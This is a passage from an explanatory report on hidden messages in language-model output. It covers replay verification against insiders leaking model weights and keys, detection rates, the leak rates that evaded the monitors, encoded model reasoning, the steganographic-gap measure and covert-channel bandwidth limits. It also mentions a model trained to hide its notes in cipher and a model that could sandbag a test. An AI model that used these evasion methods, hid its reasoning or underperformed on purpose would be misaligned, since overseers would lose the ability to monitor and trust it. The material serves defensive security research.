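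The likelihood score alone produced too many errors. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly generated tokens got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore also looked at how highly the model ranked each token. They call a token safe if it is plausible given the seed. An implausible token is suspicious if the model ranks it near the top, and dangerous if it ranks lower.

They tested this on four open-weight models with answers to 500 prompts from real chats. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was less than 0.5% of the information that the traffic could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, a provider sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, and its model takes up one terabyte, which is also 1,000 gigabytes. The time needed to steal the model rises from about one day to more than 200. (The paper writes "Gb", which normally means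 gigabits, but only gigabytes give a theft of one day.)

The one-day figure assumes that stolen data fills all the traffic, so every customer would receive gibberish. Readable answers can carry much less. If a token takes up about four bytes, a day's traffic of 1,000 gigabytes is 250 billion tokens. At 3.57 bits per token, the rate given earlier for Llama-2-7b, the theft would take nine days. At 0.26 bits, the rate for an assistant at its most predictable, it would take about four months. A delay to 200 days would make the theft take about 22 times as long in the first case and less than twice as long in the second. The real gain could be larger, because a practical method would probably stay well below these maximum rates, and because predictable text also gives the verifier fewer close calls to excuse.

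The paper is inconsistent about its false-alarm rate. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or one token in a hundred, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. The lower figure is more likely because the graphs plot the rate in percent, though no table confirms it. Even the lower rate is high for a monitor that checks every output. In later tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers averaged about 280 tokens, so roughly one innocent answer in 36 would contain a token that the verifier wrongly flagged as dangerous. The paper doesn't specify how a company should combine flagged tokens into an alarm.

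### Adding up evidence over many answers

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a rule that raises the alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, the rule raised the alarm on 98% to 100% of innocent streams, depending on the model. Innocent rounding errors occasionally produced a token that counted as dangerous, and over 250 answers this was almost certain to happen at least once. The rule also caught none of the streams in which an insider leaked data without knowing the seed. Those streams contained many mismatches, but the model ranked the served tokens highly, so the rule classed them as suspicious rather than dangerous.

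The result is evidence against using the 2025 classification this way, but it doesn't affect the ceiling, which does not depend on an alarm rule. It also shows how repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate for each answer and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 250 answers.

Counting the answers that contain a mismatch doesn't work well either, because 41% to 87% of innocent answers contained at least one, depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore consider how close the choice was at each mismatch. In the Oslo example, "wet" leads "cold" by so little that rounding could easily explain a mismatch, but rounding would be an unlikely explanation if "wet" had led by 2. For each of seven thresholds, the monitor checks whether an answer contains a mismatch where the lead was above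 that threshold.

First, the owner has to find out how often an honest server's answers exceed the thresholds. The researchers used 125 innocent answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to estimate this rate for each one. They then used a cautious upper limit on the rate, q, because the observed rate might be too low by chance.

The monitor then keeps a running product for each threshold. It starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

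1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above the threshold and 0 if it does not. The number λ determines how strongly one answer counts. The monitor sets it before seeing the answer, on the basis of earlier answers, and leaves it at zero unless mismatches above the threshold have been more common than q.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 3. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the product by 3.7, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.7. If there is no leak and the true rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, so the product does not grow on average. If a leak raises the rate to 40%, the product typically passes 200 after about 17 answers.

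The monitor averages the seven products and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. For an innocent server, the expected value of this average never exceeds 1. If more than one innocent stream in 200 ever reached 200, the owner could stop each stream at that point, and the expected value would exceed 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that one of the upper limits was too low, for a total of 1%.

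An insider without access to the seed cannot tell which token the replay will produce. In tests on four open-weight models, the monitor caught every stream in which such an insider leaked about 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no alarms on streams without hidden data.

An insider who knows the seed can predict the result of the replay and make a leak look more like rounding error. The table shows how many of these streams the monitor caught within 250 answers, at three leak rates (in bits per token) for each model.

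| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.0069 | 46% at 0.0182 | 100% at 0.0357 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.0103 | 100% at 0.0258 | 100% at 0.0474 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.0096 | 0% at 0.0238 | 2% at 0.0464 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.0068 | 0% at 0.0165 | 0% at 0.0304 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. On these models, 1.65% to 1.75% of innocent tokens were mismatches, compared with 0.40% to 0.55% on the other two, and more of the mismatches occurred where the choice had not been close. This made a leak harder to distinguish from innocent output. Small rounding errors may grow into large ones by changing which sub-networks a token goes through, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to establish the cause.

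A larger calibration set would probably help, because the upper limits are very cautious with only 125 answers. Even if no calibration answer contains a mismatch above some threshold, the upper limit on the share of innocent answers that do is 5.6%. A leak that caused such a mismatch in one answer in twenty could continue indefinitely without that threshold ever contributing to an alarm. With 12,500 calibration answers, the limit would fall to 0.06%. A larger set would help less on models whose innocent answers contain many such mismatches.

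The experiment drew its 1,000 streams for each setting at random from the same 250 test answers, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. The main support for the 1% limit is the proof. The server also handled only one request at a time. A busy commercial server's calculations vary with its load, which might produce more innocent mismatches and make it easier for an insider to hide data.

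### A terabyte and a key

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a leak of 0.0165 bits per token went unnoticed in every stream. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so leaking a one-terabyte model at this rate would take about 485 trillion tokens. Even if the insider could use all 250 billion tokens that the provider in the earlier example sends out each day, the theft would take more than five years.

An insider who hides a model's weights in its outputs could get them out sooner by compressing them first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note that ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to use, but a thief can accept a slow and costly process to restore the model afterwards. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold. After retraining on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original training data, it scored only 1.6%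 lower on a standard knowledge test. They estimate that attackers could compress weights by 16 to 100 times. The evidence for the upper end is weaker, and rests partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals.

The table shows how long the theft would take at 0.0165 bits per token. An accomplice has to receive the answers, and most of a provider's answers go to unrelated customers. The last column therefore assumes that the thieves control 10,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day (about 6,700 tokens), which is Brown and colleagues' estimate for an average user.

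| What the insider steals | Tokens needed | Using all the provider's answers | Using 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte model | 485 trillion | 5.3 years | 20,000 years |
| The same model, compressed 16 times | 30 trillion | 4 months | 1,200 years |
| The same model, compressed 100 times | 4.8 trillion | 19 days | 200 years |

The longer a theft takes, the more likely other security measures are to expose it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of discovery each day. If that chance is 1%, an attacker has an 82% chance of going undetected for 19 days, a 30% chance for four months, and practically no chance for five years. They also recommend putting a hidden mark in the weights, which could help trace a stolen copy but would not stop a theft.

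Stealing data through text at this rate is therefore impractical unless the thieves can collect a large share of the provider's output. The 19-day figure is a reason not to rely on replay verification alone, but it assumes that a leak nobody noticed in 250 answers would also go unnoticed in hundreds of millions of answers a day.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that rates this low "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets". At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 15,500 tokens, or some 23 pages of text, so a single account receiving ten pages a day would have the whole key within two and a half days. The 250 answers in the test contained about 70,000 tokens, enough for four such keys, and the monitor detected nothing.

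An insider can leak a key before an alarm is raised. At the rates estimated for insiders without the seed, and with answers of the usual length, a key would have been out before the median alarm on three of the four models. Those rates were estimated from theory, not measured from actual payloads. The owner could still replace the key after the alarm, but that may not be enough if the thieves already have data that the old key unlocks. Rinberg and colleagues point out that encrypted backups of a model may exist elsewhere, so a stolen key could be as damaging as stolen weights. They conclude that companies have to protect their backup and key systems as well as their inference servers.

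Checking only a random sample of answers also works much better against bulk theft than against the theft of a key. If 1% of answers hide something, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however many answers there are in total. Someone leaking a key may need only 56 answers of average length. If the verifier replays one answer in a hundred, it has a 57% chance of checking none of those 56. Even if it checks one or two, that would hardly be enough to raise an alarm.

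The tested leaks work only if the accomplice has token probabilities, which some leading providers already withhold. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect that a slower method could work without them.

### What the owner has to trust

Replay verification shifts trust from the inference server to other machines. The verifier must be uncompromised and run the right version of the model, and the insider must not be able to alter its results. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating the verifier as far as possible, even disconnecting it from the network most of the time. This is easier than isolating the inference server, because the verifier does not have to be fast or send answers to customers.

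The records must be complete and accurate. If the insider could send one answer and log another, the verifier would approve text that no customer received. Every outgoing answer must also correspond to a recorded request. If the owner checks only a sample, the insider must not be able to predict or influence which answers it contains, or they could hide data in the unchecked answers.

Both the 2025 ceiling and the 2026 test cover only the content of the answers. An insider might also be able to send data through the timing of the answers, much as Lampson's program varied the load on its machine, or take it out through a developer's account. The owner needs separate defences against these routes.

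The seed needs protection too. An insider who could choose it, or keep trying seeds until one produced an answer that carried the message, could send a message that the replay would reproduce exactly. Rinberg and colleagues' paper contradicts itself on who can choose the seed. Its main description of the threat lets outside attackers choose seeds, but an appendix assumes that no attacker can choose or influence them. The appendix's assumption is the safer one to build on, and the paper also advises companies not to let users set seeds.

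Keeping the seed secret is harder than keeping it fixed, because the program that picks the tokens needs random numbers derived from it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest moving that program to a separate protected component, or revealing the random numbers only after the server has committed to its calculations. They do not assume that the seed would stay secret if someone took complete control of the server, so they also tested insiders who know it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor caught every stream from insiders without the seed and none from insiders who had it, although those with the seed leaked data more slowly.

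The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the owner calibrates the monitor while the server is known to be free of leaks. Otherwise, the calibration would count an existing leak as normal. The model, hardware and typical prompts must then stay the same. If customers start asking for a different kind of text, innocent mismatches may become more common, and the owner has to calibrate again.

A replay also cannot expose a message that the approved model itself produces. If someone has secretly trained the model to leak its prompts, as in the example from the previous section, an honest verifier with the same weights will generate the same tokens. The owner therefore has to protect the weights from tampering before verification begins.

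Monitoring reduces customers' privacy, because the provider has to keep their prompts and answers long enough to check them. Rinberg and colleagues propose counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, so that staff look at a customer's text only when the count is unusually high. Before accusing anyone, the provider can respond to an alarm by generating the answer again, slowing down the account or taking the server out of service while it investigates.

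The most thorough solution would be to eliminate the rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues describe software that performs its calculations in the same order whatever the load, so that the same model on the same kind of chip always gives the same result. A single mismatch would then be evidence of a fault or tampering, and an insider could not pass off hidden data as rounding differences. But large providers often use several kinds of chips and software, and many speed up their service by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check, which makes an exact replay more complicated. Until providers can reproduce every answer exactly, small secrets are safest on machines that do not answer customers.

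## Whether reading a model's outputs is enough for oversight

Replay verification requires the model and the seed, which most overseers don't have, so they rely on reading the outputs themselves or with a program. Reading can catch text that is openly harmful, false or confidential, but it cannot show that a text carries no hidden message. This matters most where reviewed text is the only thing allowed to leave a secure system, because elsewhere a person with a secret usually has an easier way to send it. An overseer of such a system can still limit how much information a hidden message could hold, as designers of secure computers began to do in the 1980s.

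### The argument

The case against relying on review has four premises:

1. There are usually many acceptable ways to word an output.
2. An operator can use this freedom to encode a message for an informed recipient.
3. A reviewer who has only the text, and not the key, cannot reliably tell whether it carries a message.
4. Some oversight schemes treat an output as fully understood once somebody has reviewed it.

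Therefore, such review cannot rule out hidden communication.

The conclusion follows from the first three premises. The fourth makes it a practical problem, because a review that fails to rule out hidden messages misleads only people who expect it to rule them out. The argument concerns only what is possible and gives no reason to think that hidden messages are common. In the confirmed cases, people hid messages in pictures, not in text written by a model.

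A model's freedom of wording depends on the form of its output. A program that can answer only yes or no has one bit of freedom per answer. But reviewers of chatbots mostly read whole paragraphs, and even a very predictable assistant has about 26 bits of freedom in a short paragraph.

### Who can use the channel

Most people use models through hosted services, where they can hide bits only by choosing among complete answers. At three bits per answer, a 128-bit message would take 43 answers and roughly 340 requests, all of which the service would log. But this limit does not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model or controls the server. Norelli and Bronstein point out that a provider could even hide unfiltered answers inside compliant ones.

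The operator also needs a recipient who knows the method and has the key, so an employee cannot start sending hidden messages to a stranger. However, the two need to arrange this only once, perhaps long before anyone monitors them, and they can then avoid visible contact by using public posts. The arrangement may leave a written password or unusual software on a computer but leaves nothing in the text, so it is more useful to investigators than to reviewers.

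A more serious objection is that an operator with a phone doesn't need to hide messages in a model's outputs. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written by the US government's National Computer Security Center for builders of secure computers, leaves out channels that only administrators or system operators can use. It calls them an irrelevant threat because an organisation has to trust these people anyway, and they usually have more effective ways to disclose secrets.

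In an ordinary office, someone who can photograph a screen doesn't need to hide a file in hundreds of chatbot answers. Small secrets are even easier to remove. A 256-bit encryption key, for example, is 64 characters long in hexadecimal and fits on a slip of paper.

The objection fails where model output is the only information allowed out. Suppose analysts study confidential medical records in a room without phones or internet access, and may take away only reports that staff have read. They could memorise a few facts, but at the rates given earlier, a ten-page report written with a model could hide between about 220 and 3,000 characters of plain text. A hacker who has broken into an inference server from abroad is in a similar position if the company blocks all outgoing traffic except answers to customers.

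### What a reviewer can and cannot tell

A detector can help a reviewer find messages hidden by imperfect schemes, but most of its alarms will be false if such messages are rare. Where model-written text is normal, a detector does no better than chance against a perfect scheme. The third premise therefore holds for someone who has only the text, but not for a model's owner who can replay the run.

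A monitor that obtains a key may still not know what a text contains. In Norelli and Bronstein's method, the key is a secret prompt, and a different prompt can extract a different message from the same text. In their example, the false message is about as plausible as the real one. A sender under pressure could therefore hand over a false key that reveals something harmless.

The claim that overseers treat reviewed outputs as fully understood has the least evidence. A current example of review comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. The law firm Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI* (2025) reports that FINRA added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report, released on 9 December 2025. FINRA presents the report as a resource for firms to strengthen their compliance programmes.

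According to another law firm's summary, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the section covers having people review prompts and responses over time, keeping logs of both, and recording which version of a model the firm used. The stated aims are to confirm that the tools work as expected and support compliant behaviour, and to help with accountability and troubleshooting.

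A reviewer can pursue all of these aims without ruling out hidden messages, so FINRA's approach does not depend on the mistake described in the argument. A firm would make that mistake if it cited the same logs as proof that no client data had left the firm.

Anwar and colleagues describe research on automated screening, in which one language model judges whether another's written reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. They object that this assumes hidden content will look abnormal. Hidden content can look entirely normal, and odd wording can be a harmless by-product of training.

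Anwar and colleagues make a related criticism of a test that Anthropic used on its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The test looks for reasoning that the model itself has encoded, rather than messages hidden by a human operator. Anthropic's researchers have another model paraphrase the trained model's written solutions. They then train one copy of an earlier version of the model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If both copies perform equally well, hidden content apparently contributed nothing to the solutions. Anwar and colleagues point out that this result doesn't rule out hidden content, because the copies would also perform equally well if the hidden content had survived the paraphrasing, as messages hidden in the meaning did in their own experiments.

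Outside auditors who see only the prompts and answers are no better placed than a firm's own staff to find hidden messages. To find out more, they need to be able to replay the run that produced the answers.

Keeping records helps even when reading them reveals nothing, because the text can become readable years later if investigators find a key. US brokers have long had to retain their business correspondence. Decoding usually also requires the model and prompt that produced the text, and FINRA's report mentions logging prompts and the model version. Those logs could make decoding possible if the operator used the firm's own system, but would be of little use if the operator wrote the text with a private model and pasted it in.

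Ordinary review is still useful because it mostly catches openly harmful content. A chatbot that gives a customer false investment advice, or prints another client's account number, can harm anyone who reads the answer, while only someone with the key can read a hidden message. Hidden messages are also a rare threat, so a company that stopped reading outputs because it could not find them would expose its customers to more common errors.

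### How much more an informed reader learns

Anwar and colleagues propose looking for hidden messages in how readers use a text. People hide messages for someone to act on, so the recipient's decisions may reveal a message that no test of the text can find. The researchers compare two readers of similar ability, only one of whom can decode hidden content. The steganographic gap measures how much more useful the text is to the reader who can decode it.

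Let R₁ be the best score that the informed reader can achieve on some task with the text, and R₀ the best score without it. Let M₁ and M₀ be the same scores for the monitor's uninformed reader. The gap is

Δ = (R₁ − R₀) − (M₁ − M₀).

The score can be anything the overseer cares about, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. The normalised gap is Δ divided by R₁ − R₀. It is the share of the text's usefulness to the recipient that the monitor cannot get.

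Suppose a bank uses a model to write a daily market note, and two equally skilled readers predict whether a certain share will rise the next day. Without the note, both are right 50% of the time. With it, the uninformed reader, who represents the monitor, is right 60% of the time because the note contains some real analysis, and the informed reader is right 90% of the time. The note improves the uninformed reader's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the informed reader's by 40. The gap is 30 points, and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means that three quarters of the informed reader's improvement is unavailable to the monitor.

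The measure is related to the older definitions of security. If the task is only to say which texts carry a message, and half of them do, the normalised gap is 1 for a perfect scheme and 0 for one that a monitor can always detect. For the crude two-word scheme described earlier, the gap is about 0.74 for ten words and almost 0 for a thousand.

Anwar and colleagues first checked that the gap grows as more is hidden. They gave one copy of a model a plain solution to a problem, and another copy the same solution with some of its words in a simple letter-substitution cipher. As the share of enciphered words rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 to write its working notes in cipher while it planted a secret trigger in a program. The gap in recovering the trigger from the notes grew as they increased the training examples from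 2,000 to 6,000.

They also used the coin-flip texts mentioned earlier. The normalised gap was 0.92 for a reader who knew none of the four code words and 0.29 for one trained on half of them. Giving an uninformed reader more time to reason narrowed the gap on a simpler version of the code, because the reader more often worked out what the words meant.

A further test used the loan summaries from the rewriting experiments. The hidden bit gave the applicant's nationality, and the researchers had arranged the data so that nationality determined every decision. The financial facts alone predicted about 70% of the decisions. The researchers trained an uninformed reader on 1,500 ordinary summaries, and it was correct on about 68% of new ones. The informed reader was correct on every summary with a hidden bit. The table shows the uninformed reader's results on the same summaries.

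| What carries the hidden bit | Uninformed reader's accuracy (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or in lower case | 48 | 52 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 66 | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73 | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 74 | 27 |
| Neutral or sceptical tone, with invented gaps in the file | 52 | 48 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 72 | 28 |

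(Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The measure detected all six patterns, including the last two, which even heavy rewriting had left almost intact. Four of the gaps are close to 30 points, the difference between perfect knowledge and what the finances alone reveal. The figure for headings was too high because the uninformed reader was not used to summaries in that style. When that reader first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which would cut the gap to about 35 points. The large figure in the row with invented gaps is probably genuine, because those summaries contain false warnings that mislead an uninformed reader but that the informed reader knows to ignore.

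The correction for headings reflects a general weakness, which is that a gap can appear even when the text hides nothing, because the monitor's reader is less capable or less familiar with the style. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several capable readers to see whether the gap persists. They also warn that an informed model that suspects a test could deliberately do badly, making the gap look smaller.

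The overseer also has to choose the right task. The letter cipher left digits unchanged, so the gap was near zero when the readers had to solve arithmetic problems, but large when they had to find a remark written in words. A watermark produces no gap on such tasks either, because it has nothing to do with the answers. The researchers prove that for any finite list of tasks, someone could hide a message that affects none of them but matters for another task.

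A message can also stay hidden when a piece of context is missing. Suppose the hidden bit in the market note indicates only whether the share's movement will match a coin toss, with heads for up and tails for down. Before the toss, the bit is useless and a test finds no gap. Once the recipient knows the result, they can use the bit to work out which way the share will move. The recipient could also simply wait until the test is over before acting on the message.

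For messages between people, the main difficulty is finding the informed reader. A company can show the same text to two models in a controlled setting and record what each does, but a platform cannot run that test on an unknown recipient. At best, it can watch how readers act after seeing the text. A regulator might notice that one customer trades unusually well after each market note while other skilled readers gain nothing from it. But if a million readers each guessed at random whether prices would rise or fall on ten occasions, nearly a thousand would be right every time. A run of good trades can therefore justify an investigation, but it does not prove that the notes contained a hidden message.

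### Limiting a channel instead of closing it

Computer security specialists faced a similar problem decades ago. Programs that share a machine can signal to each other in many small ways, and removing them all would make the machine slow or unusable. The US Department of Defense therefore set limits on the bandwidth of these channels, the number of bits per second that each can carry. The limits appear in the chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* of its Orange Book, a standard first published in 1983 and revised in 1985.

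| Maximum bandwidth of a covert channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a system that calls itself secure |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Reduce it where practical |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, but the system should be able to record its use |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | Acceptable without such records |

Developers seeking one of the higher security ratings had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. In a system called Secure Xenix, according to the National Computer Security Center, a channel that worked by filling up a shared table carried about 48 bits per second, and one that depended on whether a directory was empty carried about half a bit per second.

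Some channels can be slowed down with little overhead. Many systems numbered programs in the order in which they started. One program could signal to another by starting or not starting a third, because the other could see whether a number had been skipped. Assigning the numbers at random reduced this channel to almost nothing, with negligible overhead. Blurring the clocks that programs could read slowed the machine by about 5% to 6%. According to the guide, records of use are less promising, because they cannot reveal what leaked if the user encrypted it first, and innocent activity can look the same as a leak.

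The thresholds were somewhat arbitrary. The Orange Book's limit was 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. The National Computer Security Center acknowledges that no specific policy justifies the two lower limits, and argues that the right limit depends on the secret. In its example, a channel of 10,000 bits per second takes over three minutes to leak one satellite image, so an hour of leaking would release less than 0.2% of a collection of 10,000 images, which might be tolerable. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit encryption key in less than 11 minutes. If the key is in use for eight hours, the Center suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

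The approach is still in the current catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute. Under one control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, organisations look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Under an optional addition, described in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, they also reduce that bandwidth to a value they choose. NIST does not include the control in its standard sets for low-, moderate- or high-risk systems, so organisations adopt it only if they decide they need it.

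The old thresholds give odd results when applied directly to language models. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens per second could carry about 13 hidden bits per second at the lowest rate given earlier for an assistant, and nearly 180 at the rate for Llama-2-7b. Under the Orange Book, the channel should be reduced at the lower figure and would be unacceptable at the higher one. But a customer who receives ten pages a day gets about 1,700 hidden bits at the lower rate, an average of 0.02 bits per second. That is far below the threshold for keeping records, but enough to send six 256-bit keys every day.

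A limit in bits per account, based on what the system has to protect, would make more sense. Suppose an owner wants a 256-bit key to take at least 90 days to leak through one account. The account could carry at most 2.8 hidden bits a day, and even the most predictable assistant would exceed that after 11 tokens. Replay verification would raise the limit to only about 170 tokens a day, if the insider had to stay at the slow rate that went unnoticed in the tests described earlier. No useful chatbot could work under such a limit, so bandwidth limits, like replay verification, protect large files much better than they protect keys.

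The most reliable way to lower the limit is to give up free text. A bank could have its model return only "accept" or "reject", each with one of sixteen standard reasons. That allows 32 possible outputs, so each carries at most five bits, whatever method the operator uses. A free-text summary of 200 tokens could hide about 52 bits at the assistant's rate and about 700 at the rate for Llama-2-7b. However, customers and staff would lose the explanation that a summary provides. A separate program outside the operator's control would have to enforce the format and release the decisions in a fixed order and schedule. Otherwise the operator could send more bits through their order or timing.

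Free text is harder to limit because nobody can be sure how much hidden information it could carry. An estimate based on the company's own model may be too low if the operator can substitute text from a less predictable model. The Orange Book required developers to estimate the maximum bandwidth of each channel. A similarly cautious estimate for free text would count every variation in wording that a reviewer would let through.

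A small payload can still cause a large loss. Anwar and colleagues note that a single bit can produce a large steganographic gap if an important decision depends on it. For example, an accomplice who wants to know whether a company is about to make a takeover bid needs only a yes or a no. The bank's five-bit form could carry that answer, so the bank would have to prevent anyone who knows about the bid from controlling what the model sends out.
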